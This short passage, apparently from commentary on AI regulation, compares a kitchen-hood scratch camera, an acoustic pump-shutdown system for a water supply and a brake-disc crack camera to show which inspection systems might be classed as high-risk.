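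A camera that rejects kitchen hoods for scratches has no safety function and would normally not be high-risk. An acoustic system that shuts down a failing pump in a public water supply could be high-risk. A factory camera that looks for cracks in brake discs is a less obvious case. A missed crack could cause an accident, but the camera is not a component of the car, so on a plain reading the car's safety rules alone would not make it high-risk.
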